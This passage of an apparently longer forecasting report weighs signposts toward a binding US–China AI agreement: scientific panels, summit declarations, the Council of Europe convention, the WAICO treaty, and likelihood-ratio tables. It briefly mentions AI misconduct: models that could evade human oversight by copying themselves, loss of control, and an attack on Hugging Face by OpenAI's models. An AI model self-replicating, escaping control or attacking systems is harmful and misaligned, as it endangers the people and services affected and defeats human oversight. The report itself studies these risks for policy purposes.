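This is close to what Haas had in mind, because the participants share a policy as well as a diagnosis. The UN panel is not close to it, because its mandate forbids it to recommend policy. Bengio defended the rule at a United Nations briefing, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. He is probably right, but the rule also keeps the panel from pressing governments to act on the facts and common terms it supplies.

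Most participants in the dialogues already worried about catastrophic AI risk before they attended, so their agreement doesn't show that scientists in general agree. They also hold little formal power. The Mediterranean scientists Haas studied made a difference from inside ministries, so a better sign for AI would be a dialogue participant joining one of the two governments' negotiating teams.

The Singapore Consensus is broader but asks for less. Researchers from American and Chinese institutions, including staff of leading AI companies, first produced it in 2025 as a list of research priorities. They argued that competitors can share some safety research because they all benefit from it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a chapter on controlling highly capable systems and a companion report with ten principles for AI agents, such as giving an agent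 no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it. These could inform technical standards. But a scientist can agree that control deserves more research while opposing every limit on AI development, and a government can fund the research for purely commercial reasons.

### What convergence would look like

The IPCC uses **line-by-line approval**. Its scientists write the full reports, but government delegates must agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. This makes it harder for a government to dispute the science later, because its own officials accepted the wording. It also lets governments remove material they dislike. In 2014, they cut figures from a summary after a disagreement over grouping countries' emissions by income.

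No government has approved either AI assessment this way, and the slowness of the process is a good reason not to ask for it every year. The IPCC takes five to seven years to produce each full set of reports. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report in about a month and a half, using data only up to May, and the Hugging Face attack made it out of date within weeks. Having governments approve only a short list of findings might be a workable compromise.

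**Shared thresholds** would make a general worry specific enough for a treaty by defining the test, the score and the conditions under which a model counts as dangerous. The dialogues' red lines are mostly principles like "AI should not help people make weapons". The UN panel found that developers still define their own risk thresholds, without standardised evaluation or outside checks, so governments haven't agreed on shared thresholds either.

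**Narrower ranges of expert estimates** are the easiest signpost to measure, but estimates have barely narrowed so far. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics and people worried about AI spent eight weeks trying to resolve their differences. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, which left the worried group's estimate more than 160 times as high. The incidents of 2026 may have moved some sceptics since then, but only asking similar people the same questions again would show whether they did. If experts converged on a low estimate, governments would have less reason to sign an agreement.

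The table gives rough judgements about what might happen by the end of 2027, starting from the illustrative forecast of 5%.

| Event | Chance if an agreement is coming / if none is | Forecast if it happens / if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The UN panel publishes its first comprehensive report | 97% / 94% | 5.2% / 2.6% |
| The range of expert estimates of catastrophic risk halves | 15% / 12% | 6.2% / 4.8% |
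| The United States backs either assessment | 30% / 12% | 11.6% / 4.0% |
| The United States and China approve the same summary line by line | 12% / 2% | 24% / 4.5% |
| Both governments publish the same measurable danger threshold | 15% / 2% | 28% / 4.4% |

American backing for an international scientific assessment would change the forecast more than Chinese backing, because China has already given some and the United States would be reversing a public position. Endorsement of a particular finding by the administration, such as the lack of reliable methods for controlling autonomous systems, would be even better evidence, since critics could then ask why it allowed companies to keep building such systems.

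The US–China incident channel, which still has no public definition of a reportable incident, may provide an early test of Haas's theory. The UN panel's September brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. If both governments adopted that wording in their reporting rules, scientists would have supplied the common terms that Haas expected. Most of the evidence about a treaty would come from the publication of the rules, which already has its own update, so using the panel's definition would add only a little to the forecast change.

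## What AI summits put on their agendas

While scientists' warnings about AI grew stronger, the declarations from governments' AI summits stopped mentioning severe risks. The 2023 declaration warned of "catastrophic" harm, but the 2026 one doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". This change is weaker evidence against a future binding agreement than it seems, because none of these summits was meant to negotiate one.

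### Four summits

Britain called its meeting at Bletchley Park in November 2023 the AI Safety Summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) says the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The countries that joined the declaration, including the United States, China and the United Kingdom, agreed to cooperate on research and policy and to meet again in 2024, which is the only date in the text.

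In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the short *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which gives equal weight to safety, innovation and inclusivity. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further than any other AI summit has. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024) describes models that could help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons, or could evade human oversight by copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the statement, according to *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (MLex,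 2024).

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such proposals (AI Action Summit, 2025). It praises the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, but the only risks it names are those to "information integrity". Its priorities include digital divides, energy use and jobs. Some governments may have kept working on thresholds in private, but the UN panel found in 2026 that developers still set their own. ThePrint reported that China signed the Paris statement, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

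All three returned for New Delhi in February 2026 and were among the 92 countries and organisations on the list published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Signing it committed countries to so little that the United States joined a day after the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to Aletihad (2026). China also signed, though TIME described it as all but absent from the summit.

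| Text | Severe risks | Commitment with a date | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | A central subject | Meet again in 2024 (kept) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Not described | None beyond the next summit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Described in detail | Proposals on thresholds before Paris (none in the Paris text) | Yes | No | Yes |
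| Paris statement, 2025 | Absent | None | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Absent | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, which required almost nothing of them. China did not support the one text that set governments a specific task with a deadline. Signatures from both countries on a summit declaration are therefore almost no evidence that a treaty is coming.

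### Counting the words

A simple count supports the impression that safety gave way to development. The figures below cover the four main declarations, excluding their titles and lists of countries.

| | Bletchley | Seoul (leaders) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,100 | 650 | 750 | 800 |
| "Safe" or "safety" | 15 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| "Risk" or "risks" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
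| "Access", "accessible" or "accessibility" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Because the Seoul text is short, it mentions safety more often per 1,000 words than the Bletchley text does, about 18 times against 14. Mentions of "risk" fell from 16 per 1,000 words in the Bletchley text to 6 in the Seoul text, so in the main declarations mentions of risk fell before mentions of safety did.

The count is crude, since two of the six mentions of safety in Paris only refer back to the earlier summits. The New Delhi text uses "secure" or "security" four times, so the subject did not vanish completely, but the first remedy it lists is "industry-led voluntary measures". Brookings (2026) also saw the New Delhi summit as a shift from safety towards diffusion, adoption and development. It said the American signature hinted that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal institutions.

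### The calendar

G20 leaders meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at a Miami resort that Trump's family owns. Local experts think AI may be a major topic (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*), but the preparations suggest that limits on AI won't be. In September a White House official said Washington would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada had signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

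The United States largely got what it wanted from the G20 ministers. In their statement of 2 September (G20, 2026), they call on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies" and set out the Carolina Principles, which favour research funding, faster commercialisation and the use of existing regulators where possible. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage about comparing test data between trading partners. All the members, including China, backed the principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026).

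At the start of October, the leaders' personal representatives met in Washington to discuss a draft declaration for the G20 summit in Miami (Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026)). If the final version repeats the September language on AI, the forecast should not change, because Washington's view was already known and China's consent to a text about sovereignty is consistent with its dislike of foreign inspectors. A new G20 working group on frontier AI risks would be a surprise, since the host has been trying to prevent one.

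The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance has a wider membership and a broader agenda. All 193 member states could take part in its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside companies and researchers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists four themes: AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. Some participants in a later Brookings discussion found the session too abstract. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet authorised any after that.

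The next summit in the Bletchley series takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, on the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. The second brings back the word "safe", which was missing from New Delhi. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches as goals, but doesn't mention negotiating rules. The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit, according to Swissinfo.

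A more ambitious agenda may come from Britain, which hosts the G20 in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a summary of an Economist article by the Russian state agency Sputnik, reports that the British prime minister told the magazine the theme would be global standards for regulating AI. He said Britain hoped to mediate between the United States and China, but admitted that it would not be easy to design controls both would accept. Announcing a theme takes little effort, so a better signpost is whether Washington and Beijing send people to work on the standards before the leaders arrive.

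### A deadline of 31 December

The Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines for AI that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Maria Ressa, who now co-chairs the UN scientific panel, announced the call at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The organisers left the choice of red lines to governments but suggested some, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command and forbidding systems that copy themselves without human control.

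More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed at the launch, though none of them could commit a government. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba and former presidents of Ireland and Colombia.

Less than four weeks before the deadline, no such agreement exists, and governments do not appear to have started negotiating one. Miami is the last large summit before then, and its host opposes even a new committee. The closest the United States and China have come to agreeing on a red line is still the Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which predates the call by ten months and has no enforcement mechanism.

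The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline, but that should barely change the forecast for a later agreement. The call allowed 15 months, with no negotiations under way. The ozone treaty took 30 months from its framework convention, and Kyoto took 32 months from its negotiating mandate. Suppose governments had a 2% chance of meeting the deadline if a binding US–China agreement was coming within a few years, and practically none otherwise. Missing the deadline would then lower a 5% forecast of such an agreement to 4.9%, and a forecast that falls as time passes already includes that reduction. Campaigners who set another deadline could make it more informative by adding earlier milestones, such as a negotiating mandate within a year.

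### Falling demand or a change of venue

The summit texts may suggest that governments want rules less than they did in 2023. The American record fits this reading well, from the refusal in Paris to the campaign against new bodies at the G20. The UN's consultations before the Global Dialogue also support it. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Demand for safety rules therefore still exists, but it comes mainly from groups outside government, which can't sign treaties.

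The other reading is that the United States and China have taken the serious issues elsewhere. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said that Washington had hollowed out the G20 agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for the two presidents to meet. There is a precedent in the nuclear test ban, which a UN-backed disarmament committee discussed in Geneva in 1962 and 1963 but three governments settled among themselves in Moscow. A forecaster who judged the prospects by the committee's agenda would have missed the treaty.

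The dates count against the second reading. Severe risks had disappeared from the summit text by February 2025, 15 months before Trump and Xi agreed to start AI talks. The earlier talks under Biden had stopped after one meeting, so there was no serious bargaining for the subject to move to. The host countries' priorities better explain the Paris and New Delhi texts, since both summits were also trade fairs. The number of signatories probably mattered too, because it is much harder to get 92 signatures than 28 on a paragraph about AI evading human control.

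For late 2026, the second reading, that bargaining has moved to private bilateral talks, is more plausible. The two governments have at least discussed incident reports and pre-release tests with each other, while the G20 statement mentions neither. But their talks have not produced a limit, and the move is encouraging only if the talks make progress. If bargaining has moved, the bilateral texts should become more specific even while summit statements stay vague. The missing November round is weak evidence against such a move.

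A bland declaration from Geneva next June would hardly change the forecast, because one is likely whether or not an agreement is coming. If the chance of a bland declaration is 85% when an agreement is coming and 92% when none is, seeing one would lower a 5% forecast to 4.6%. Someone who starts with the Metaculus forecast of June 2026 has no reason to lower it for the weak New Delhi text, because those forecasters had already had four months to read it.

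### Agenda changes worth watching

Summits routinely produce new themes, networks, voluntary pledges and announcements of the next host. At Seoul, for example, the UK government reported that 16 companies, some of them Chinese, promised to set thresholds for unmanageable risks. Compliance has been patchy. The events below would take the process further. Their probabilities are rough judgements through the end of 2027, and the forecasts start from 5%.

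| Event | Chance if an agreement is coming / if none is | Forecast if it happens / if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China both sign another voluntary declaration | 85% / 80% | 5.3% / 3.8% |
| Both sign a declaration that names catastrophic risk | 40% / 30% | 6.6% / 4.3% |
| Both join a plan to agree on risk thresholds by a fixed date | 20% / 6% | 15% / 4.3% |
| Both support a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument | 20% / 3% | 26% / 4.2% |
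| Officials from both work in a drafting group on a single text | 12% / 0.6% | 51% / 4.5% |

The table's figure for a mandate is high because AI has not reached negotiations and, in most futures without an agreement, probably never will. A mandate would therefore rule out many of those futures. The failed talks on Kyoto and fissile material had mandates too, but governments had already taken those issues far enough to negotiate or try to. Talks on AI could still stall, as those on fissile material did. A mandate that set a deadline and let negotiators proceed without unanimity would be stronger evidence of a coming agreement than the table assumes.

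A treaty text is informative only if the right governments are working on it. Researchers have already published complete drafts, and any friendly government could submit one to a summit. A draft in which American and Chinese negotiators had put square brackets around the wording they still disputed would be far more significant, even if most of the text were in brackets, because both sides would have accepted that there was something to settle.

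The General Assembly will soon have to decide whether the Global Dialogue continues after May 2027. Renewing it in its present form would be routine. If the Assembly also asked it to prepare negotiations, the votes of the United States and China would matter most.

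## AI agreements without the United States or China

Two international AI treaties exist, but neither has both the United States and China as signatories. The United States has signed one from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. China wrote the other, which sets up an organisation in Shanghai whose members are mostly developing countries. Neither treaty limits the training of advanced AI, so new signatories are only weak evidence that the United States and China will accept such limits.

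### The European convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding treaty to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty requires governments to protect privacy and equality, assess the risks of AI systems and offer remedies to people whose rights a system has violated (Council of the European Union, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). For example, if a city used AI to decide who gets housing support, a rejected applicant should be able to find out that AI was used and challenge the decision.

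Each government must also consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but the convention doesn't name any. Governments report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which can't inspect laboratories or impose fines. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported criticism of the weak enforcement and loopholes as soon as the convention opened for signature.

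The Council of Europe's AI convention exempts most of what a treaty on frontier AI would cover. It excludes national defence, and governments needn't apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. For private companies, a government can either apply the convention's main obligations or take other "appropriate measures". Norway and the EU chose to apply the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database.

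The convention is not yet in force. It can take effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it and at least three more months have passed. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The EU is not a Council of Europe member, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 24 October, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

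The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. A signature only obliges a country to avoid undermining the treaty while it decides whether to join. A later government can end that duty by announcing that it won't join, as the Bush administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Trump's hostility to global AI rules makes ratification unlikely while he is in office.

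The United States signed the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention in 2001 and ratified it five years later, which was easier because American law already met most of the requirements. A later president might find the Council's AI convention equally easy to accept, but accepting it for that reason would be weak evidence that the United States would limit training runs.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

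The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is also based on a treaty. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation and reports that 29 countries signed the treaty on 16 July 2026. The signatories include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela.

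Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). There were 38 members by 19 August, and China's foreign ministry gave the same number on 9 November, so the summer's rapid growth had apparently stopped.

The published descriptions of WAICO focus on cooperation, and none mentions limits on models or inspections of laboratories. Chinese state television reported that WAICO's first priority is to help developing countries build AI capacity, and that it will match countries that need technology with those that can supply it. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a telecommunications body of post-Soviet states, lists the promotion of safe AI among the aims and common technical standards among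 the main functions. But the state television report said that membership would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development.

*China passes law against cross-border corruption* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Xinhua later quoted the foreign ministry as saying that China was the first country to do so. This matters less than Chinese ratification of an AI treaty normally would, because China proposed the agreement, will host the resulting organisation, and has to give up very little. It would have ratified the agreement whether or not it ever intended to accept limits.

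Asia Times reported that China had forged "AI partnerships with 28 nations" at the Shanghai conference in July. These are probably the WAICO signatures, since the organisation's 29 original signatories are China and 28 others, and they signed the day before the date Asia Times gives. A forecaster who counted both the partnerships and WAICO would almost certainly be counting the same signatures twice.

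Trump and Xi agreed on AI talks in May, two months before the partnerships were signed. The dates therefore don't support the view of some Chinese commentators, quoted by Asia Times, that the partnerships frightened Washington into asking for the talks. That view would imply that a bloc around one power could push the other towards an agreement.

### What middle powers could do

Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, which have economic or diplomatic weight but can't match the United States or China. In a January 2026 speech that was more about independence than safety, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to act together. He said Canada was working with other democracies on AI so that they would not have to choose between dominant states and giant computing companies.

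In 2025, Alex Amadori and colleagues went much further, proposing that middle powers first sign an agreement against superintelligence, then use trade restrictions and other pressure to make the superpowers join. No group of middle powers appears to have opened such a treaty for signature in 2026, or even begun negotiating one.

The proposal is more plausible than it sounds, because the United States and China both depend on other countries for chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two of the three companies that make memory for AI chips are South Korean. If the Dutch and South Korean governments withheld these products from any country that refused limits on AI, the United States and China could not ignore them.

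So far Washington has been the one to use this leverage. Asia Times notes that the United States has kept ASML's best machines out of China since 2019. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, so they seem very unlikely to cut off the United States to enforce an AI treaty. They might refuse to supply China, but that would be another American-led export control.

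### How a smaller agreement could grow

An AI agreement without the United States or China can still supply model clauses for later negotiators to copy. Russia and China never joined the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention and supported a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted the UN treaty in December 2024. The treaty borrowed much of the older convention's language. China signed it in October 2025, but the United States did not. The shared wording saved the diplomats work, but it did not bring the two powers into the same treaty.

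Countries can use **market access** to regulate companies whose governments stay outside an agreement. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers that sell the most powerful models in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for meeting these duties, while Meta refused.

The threat of losing market access is much better at spreading tests than limits. Suppose a company makes $10 billion a year in profit from the countries in an agreement. It would accept tests costing $1 billion a year to stay in those markets, but it would leave if staying required a limit on its training runs that cost it $30 billion in profit elsewhere. European law also does little about a model that a company uses only inside its American laboratory.

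An **existing institution** might save time if the United States and China later decided to join an agreement. The encouraging example in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* is Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States could have built its own system but gave up some control in return for the good publicity of an international one. The Soviet Union set up a rival organisation in 1971 and didn't join Intelsat until 1991.

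The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, is a discouraging example because the United States still has not joined, even though other governments rewrote the mining rules in 1994, largely to meet American objections. Forethought attributes this to the Authority's lack of weighted voting. WAICO promises its members "sovereign equality". If that means one vote each, the United States would have one of 39 votes in an organisation based in Shanghai.

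### Landmines and nuclear weapons

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is the best evidence that a treaty can change the behaviour of countries outside it. Canada started the negotiations after UN talks that required consensus had failed to produce a ban on anti-personnel mines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and the number fell to about a dozen. The United States stopped producing them in 1997 and has hardly used any since the Gulf War of 1991.

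The treaty was not the only reason for this restraint. Congress had stopped American exports of antipersonnel mines in 1992, and China restricted its own exports in 1996. The restraint weakened when governments felt threatened. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine, and in 2024 Biden agreed to send American mines to Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland had left the treaty by the end of February 2026. The United States, Russia and China stayed out in 1997 and still have not joined.

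The nuclear weapons ban has had much less effect. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the same number that had signed the mine ban. It took effect in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations or has joined since, and they have kept modernising their arsenals.

The most likely reason for the difference is that an army can replace landmines with other weapons, while nuclear-armed governments think their survival may depend on the bomb. The mine ban also included most of America's NATO allies, so American commanders had to plan around it in joint operations, whereas no NATO member has joined the nuclear ban.

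Limits on training the most capable models look more like the nuclear case, because the United States and China both see AI as central to their power. A ban on a narrow use that neither military values much would be closer to the landmine case. Even then, a forecaster should expect the two countries to change their behaviour somewhat long before they sign, and they may never sign. A change in behaviour would not count as a binding agreement.

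### Momentum or rival blocs?

The growth of both treaties could also mean that a global agreement is getting harder to reach. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, compares the contest between the United States and China, which is partly over who sets the world's AI rules, to the Cold War. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes American pressure on countries to pick a side.

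The easiest way to test this is to count the countries in both groups. Forty-seven countries support the European convention, counting the EU's 27 members, and WAICO has 38 members. If both groups were chosen at random from the UN's 193 members, about nine countries would be in both. Georgia is the only country that clearly is. Serbia, a member of the Council of Europe, has joined WAICO but has not signed the convention.

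Few countries have joined both treaties, partly because one began in Europe and the other recruited mainly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. The small overlap is still a bad sign, since countries in both would be well placed to mediate. American penalties for joining WAICO would be a worse sign, because they would enforce the separation.

A later merger would be easier if WAICO's technical standards defined an AI system in much the same way as the European convention. The convention's definition is nearly the same as that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes the United States. But a shared definition would be weak evidence of any wish for limits, because engineers want common standards for trade anyway.

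The rules for how new countries join are more revealing. China didn't help negotiate the European convention, so it could join only after the convention took effect, and any existing party could block it. China says it welcomes more members to WAICO, but that matters little if the United States would never join.

The probabilities below are rough judgements about what might happen by the end of 2027, starting from the illustrative forecast of 5%.

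| Event | Chance if an agreement is coming / if none is | Forecast if it happens / if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO reaches 50 members | 60% / 58% | 5.2% / 4.8% |
| The European convention enters into force | 55% / 50% | 5.5% / 4.5% |
| Ten countries belong to both treaties | 12% / 6% | 9.5% / 4.7% |
| The United States ratifies the European convention | 2% / 0.5% | 17% / 4.9% |
| The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea sign a treaty limiting training | 6% / 1.5% | 17% / 4.8% |
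| The United States sends official observers to WAICO | 10% / 2% | 21% / 4.6% |
| The United States penalises countries for joining WAICO | 10% / 20% | 2.6% / 5.6% |

American ratification has a high ratio because it would reverse Trump's position, even though the convention demands little. Sending observers to the organisation led by China would be easier than ratifying and could happen sooner. It would also show that Washington would accept some role for that organisation in AI governance, which Beijing would probably want from any larger deal.

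## Comparing and combining the signposts

Most news about an AI agreement should change the forecast very little, whichever of the nine kinds of signpost it belongs to. But each kind includes a few rare events that should change it a lot. The table gives rough judgements of the likelihood ratios at both ends of this range, with the main reason for each.

| Signpost | Cost to the sender | Ease of reversal | Time before an agreement | False alarms | Direction | Likelihood ratio, and why |
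|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements and talks | Almost none, until the rules bind companies | A speech takes a day to reverse | Weeks to years | Very common | Either | 0.25–6: speeches are free, but suspending talks or binding companies is not |
| Chip export controls | High, mostly for chip sellers | Easy; Washington reversed its H20 decision in three months | Unknown | Very common | Almost none; up for an open exchange | 0.9–10: trade explains most changes, but not chips exchanged for an AI commitment |
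| Verification technology | Low for a prototype, high for opening a data centre | A government can end a trial but can't unlearn the results | About two years for the 1988 nuclear experiment | Common | Up | 1–15: donors fund prototypes anyway, but a joint trial needs both governments |
| Joint testing | Low for attending, high for sharing an unreleased model | Easy | Perhaps one to three years | Common | Up | 1.4–10: a meeting is easy, but letting a rival inspect a secret model is not |
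| US law | High for developers | Hard; Congress must act again | From nine years before (ozone) to 18 months after (chemical weapons) | Common | Up; down if Congress only overrides state laws | 0.3–16: most bills have domestic aims, but a cap that waits for China does not |
| Company positions | None for an essay, high for lost sales | Easy | One year for DuPont | Common | Up | 1.2–7: some companies always ask for limits, but a Chinese one would need Beijing's tolerance |
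| Scientific assessments | Low | Harder once governments approve the text | Two to five years | Very common | Slightly up | 1–7.5: reports appear on schedule, but a shared danger threshold needs two governments |
| Summit agendas | Almost none | Easy | Two to three years for a mandate | Very common | Almost none; up for joint drafting | 0.9–20: hosts choose themes, but joint drafting means both sides see something to settle |
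| Agreements without the great powers | Low for members | Fairly easy | Many years, if ever | Very common | Almost none; down if Washington punishes members | 0.5–5: members give up little, but American observers at WAICO would reverse US policy |

The ratios vary much more within a row than between rows, so a story's topic, such as chips or summits, is a poor guide to how much it should change the forecast. Cost alone is also a poor guide, as the chip rules show. Nearly all the events with the highest ratios require the US or Chinese government to accept something it has so far refused.

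A high ratio doesn't make a signpost worth watching if the event is very unlikely. McCaslin and colleagues therefore rank questions by how much of the uncertainty about the final outcome the answer would remove on average. If the chance of an agreement starts at 5%, learning whether chips are openly exchanged for an AI commitment would remove 6.6% of the uncertainty, assuming the exchange has a 20% chance when an agreement is coming and a 2% chance when none is. Learning whether the US–China AI dialogue has a second round, or a date for one, by the end of March 2027 would remove almost as much, 6.5%, because the answer could easily go either way, even though its ratios are much closer to 1. Learning whether a federal law that only requires transparency passes would remove less than 0.1%.

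### Five signs of one thaw

No single signpost resolves much of the uncertainty, but multiplying the ratios of several overstates the evidence when they have a common cause.

Suppose relations between the United States and China thaw with probability 0.8 if an agreement is coming and 0.3 if none is. Five signs, perhaps a warm summit, a tariff truce, looser chip controls, a meeting of AI testers and a friendly joint statement, each appear with probability 0.8 in a thaw and 0.2 otherwise. Apart from the thaw, nothing connects them to each other or to an agreement. The ratio for one sign is

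$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.68}{0.38} \approx 1.8$$

Multiplying five of these gives about 18, which would lift a 5% forecast to 49%. The correct ratio for all five together is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8^5 + 0.2 \times 0.2^5}{0.3 \times 0.8^5 + 0.7 \times 0.2^5} \approx 2.7$$

and the forecast should rise only to 12%.

| Signs seen, with none missing | Forecast from multiplying | Correct forecast |
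|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 14% | 11% |
| 3 | 23% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 35% | 12.2% |
| 5 | 49% | 12.3% |

After two or three signs, the forecaster is nearly sure that there is a thaw, and further signs barely change the forecast. Even complete certainty of a thaw would have a ratio of only 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so no number of these signs could raise the forecast above 12.3%.

The most important number is how often relations thaw without an agreement following. Someone who puts that probability at 0.1 instead of 0.3 should forecast a 29% chance of an agreement after five signs. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* recommends disagreeing this way, with one forecaster using another's structure but her own probabilities. This is usually more productive than arguing over five separate updates.

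Forecasters seem to allow for overlap when asked about combinations of events. McCaslin and colleagues asked skilled forecasters how four warning events would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. Considered separately, the events would multiply the estimates by 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4 on average. Multiplying these figures together gives about 1,400, which would raise the group's later average estimate of 0.94% far above 100%. When seven of the forecasters considered all four events together, their combined answer was a factor of 10.7. The comparison is rough because the separate figures came from earlier surveys and one person's answers pushed up the largest of them.

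### Which signs share a cause

Much of the encouraging news of 2026, including the trade truce, the AI incident channel and Bessent's talk of sharing test methods, could come from a single improvement in US-China relations. Trump and Xi held hands and briefly hugged in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). At the September summit where the two countries agreed on the channel, they also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The channel may therefore owe as much to general caution about accidents as to any interest in limiting AI.

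Some of these are stages or reports of a single dialogue, which a reader could easily count four times. In May, Trump and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, and officials first met in September. Days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported an agreement to hold a dialogue. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) announced the launch in its headline, based on a speech by Bessent.

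Fear after an AI accident is another shared cause. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models was one of Amodei's reasons for wanting to slow down, and the UN scientific panel wrote a brief about the attack. Campaigners also cited the summer's incidents when they asked the Senate for binding rules. These three responses are in different rows of the table, but they partly reflect the same alarm.

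Evidence is more independent when it bears on a different requirement for an agreement:

- **Political will** is what most of the diplomatic news is about. Washington's will and Beijing's are partly separate, so a Chinese offer to admit inspectors would add something new even after a long run of friendly American statements.
- **Technical feasibility** depends more on engineering. If an independent team tried for months to cheat a set of network taps and failed, that would be useful news even in the middle of a trade war.
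- **Legal capacity** depends largely on domestic politics, especially in the United States. It still affects diplomacy a little. Brookings argued that the new executive order on AI companies gave the Trump administration something to bring to the talks.

Chip controls are hard to classify. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials kept them out of the September AI talks. But Bessent was involved in both the controls and the talks, and a worse relationship between the two countries would harm both.

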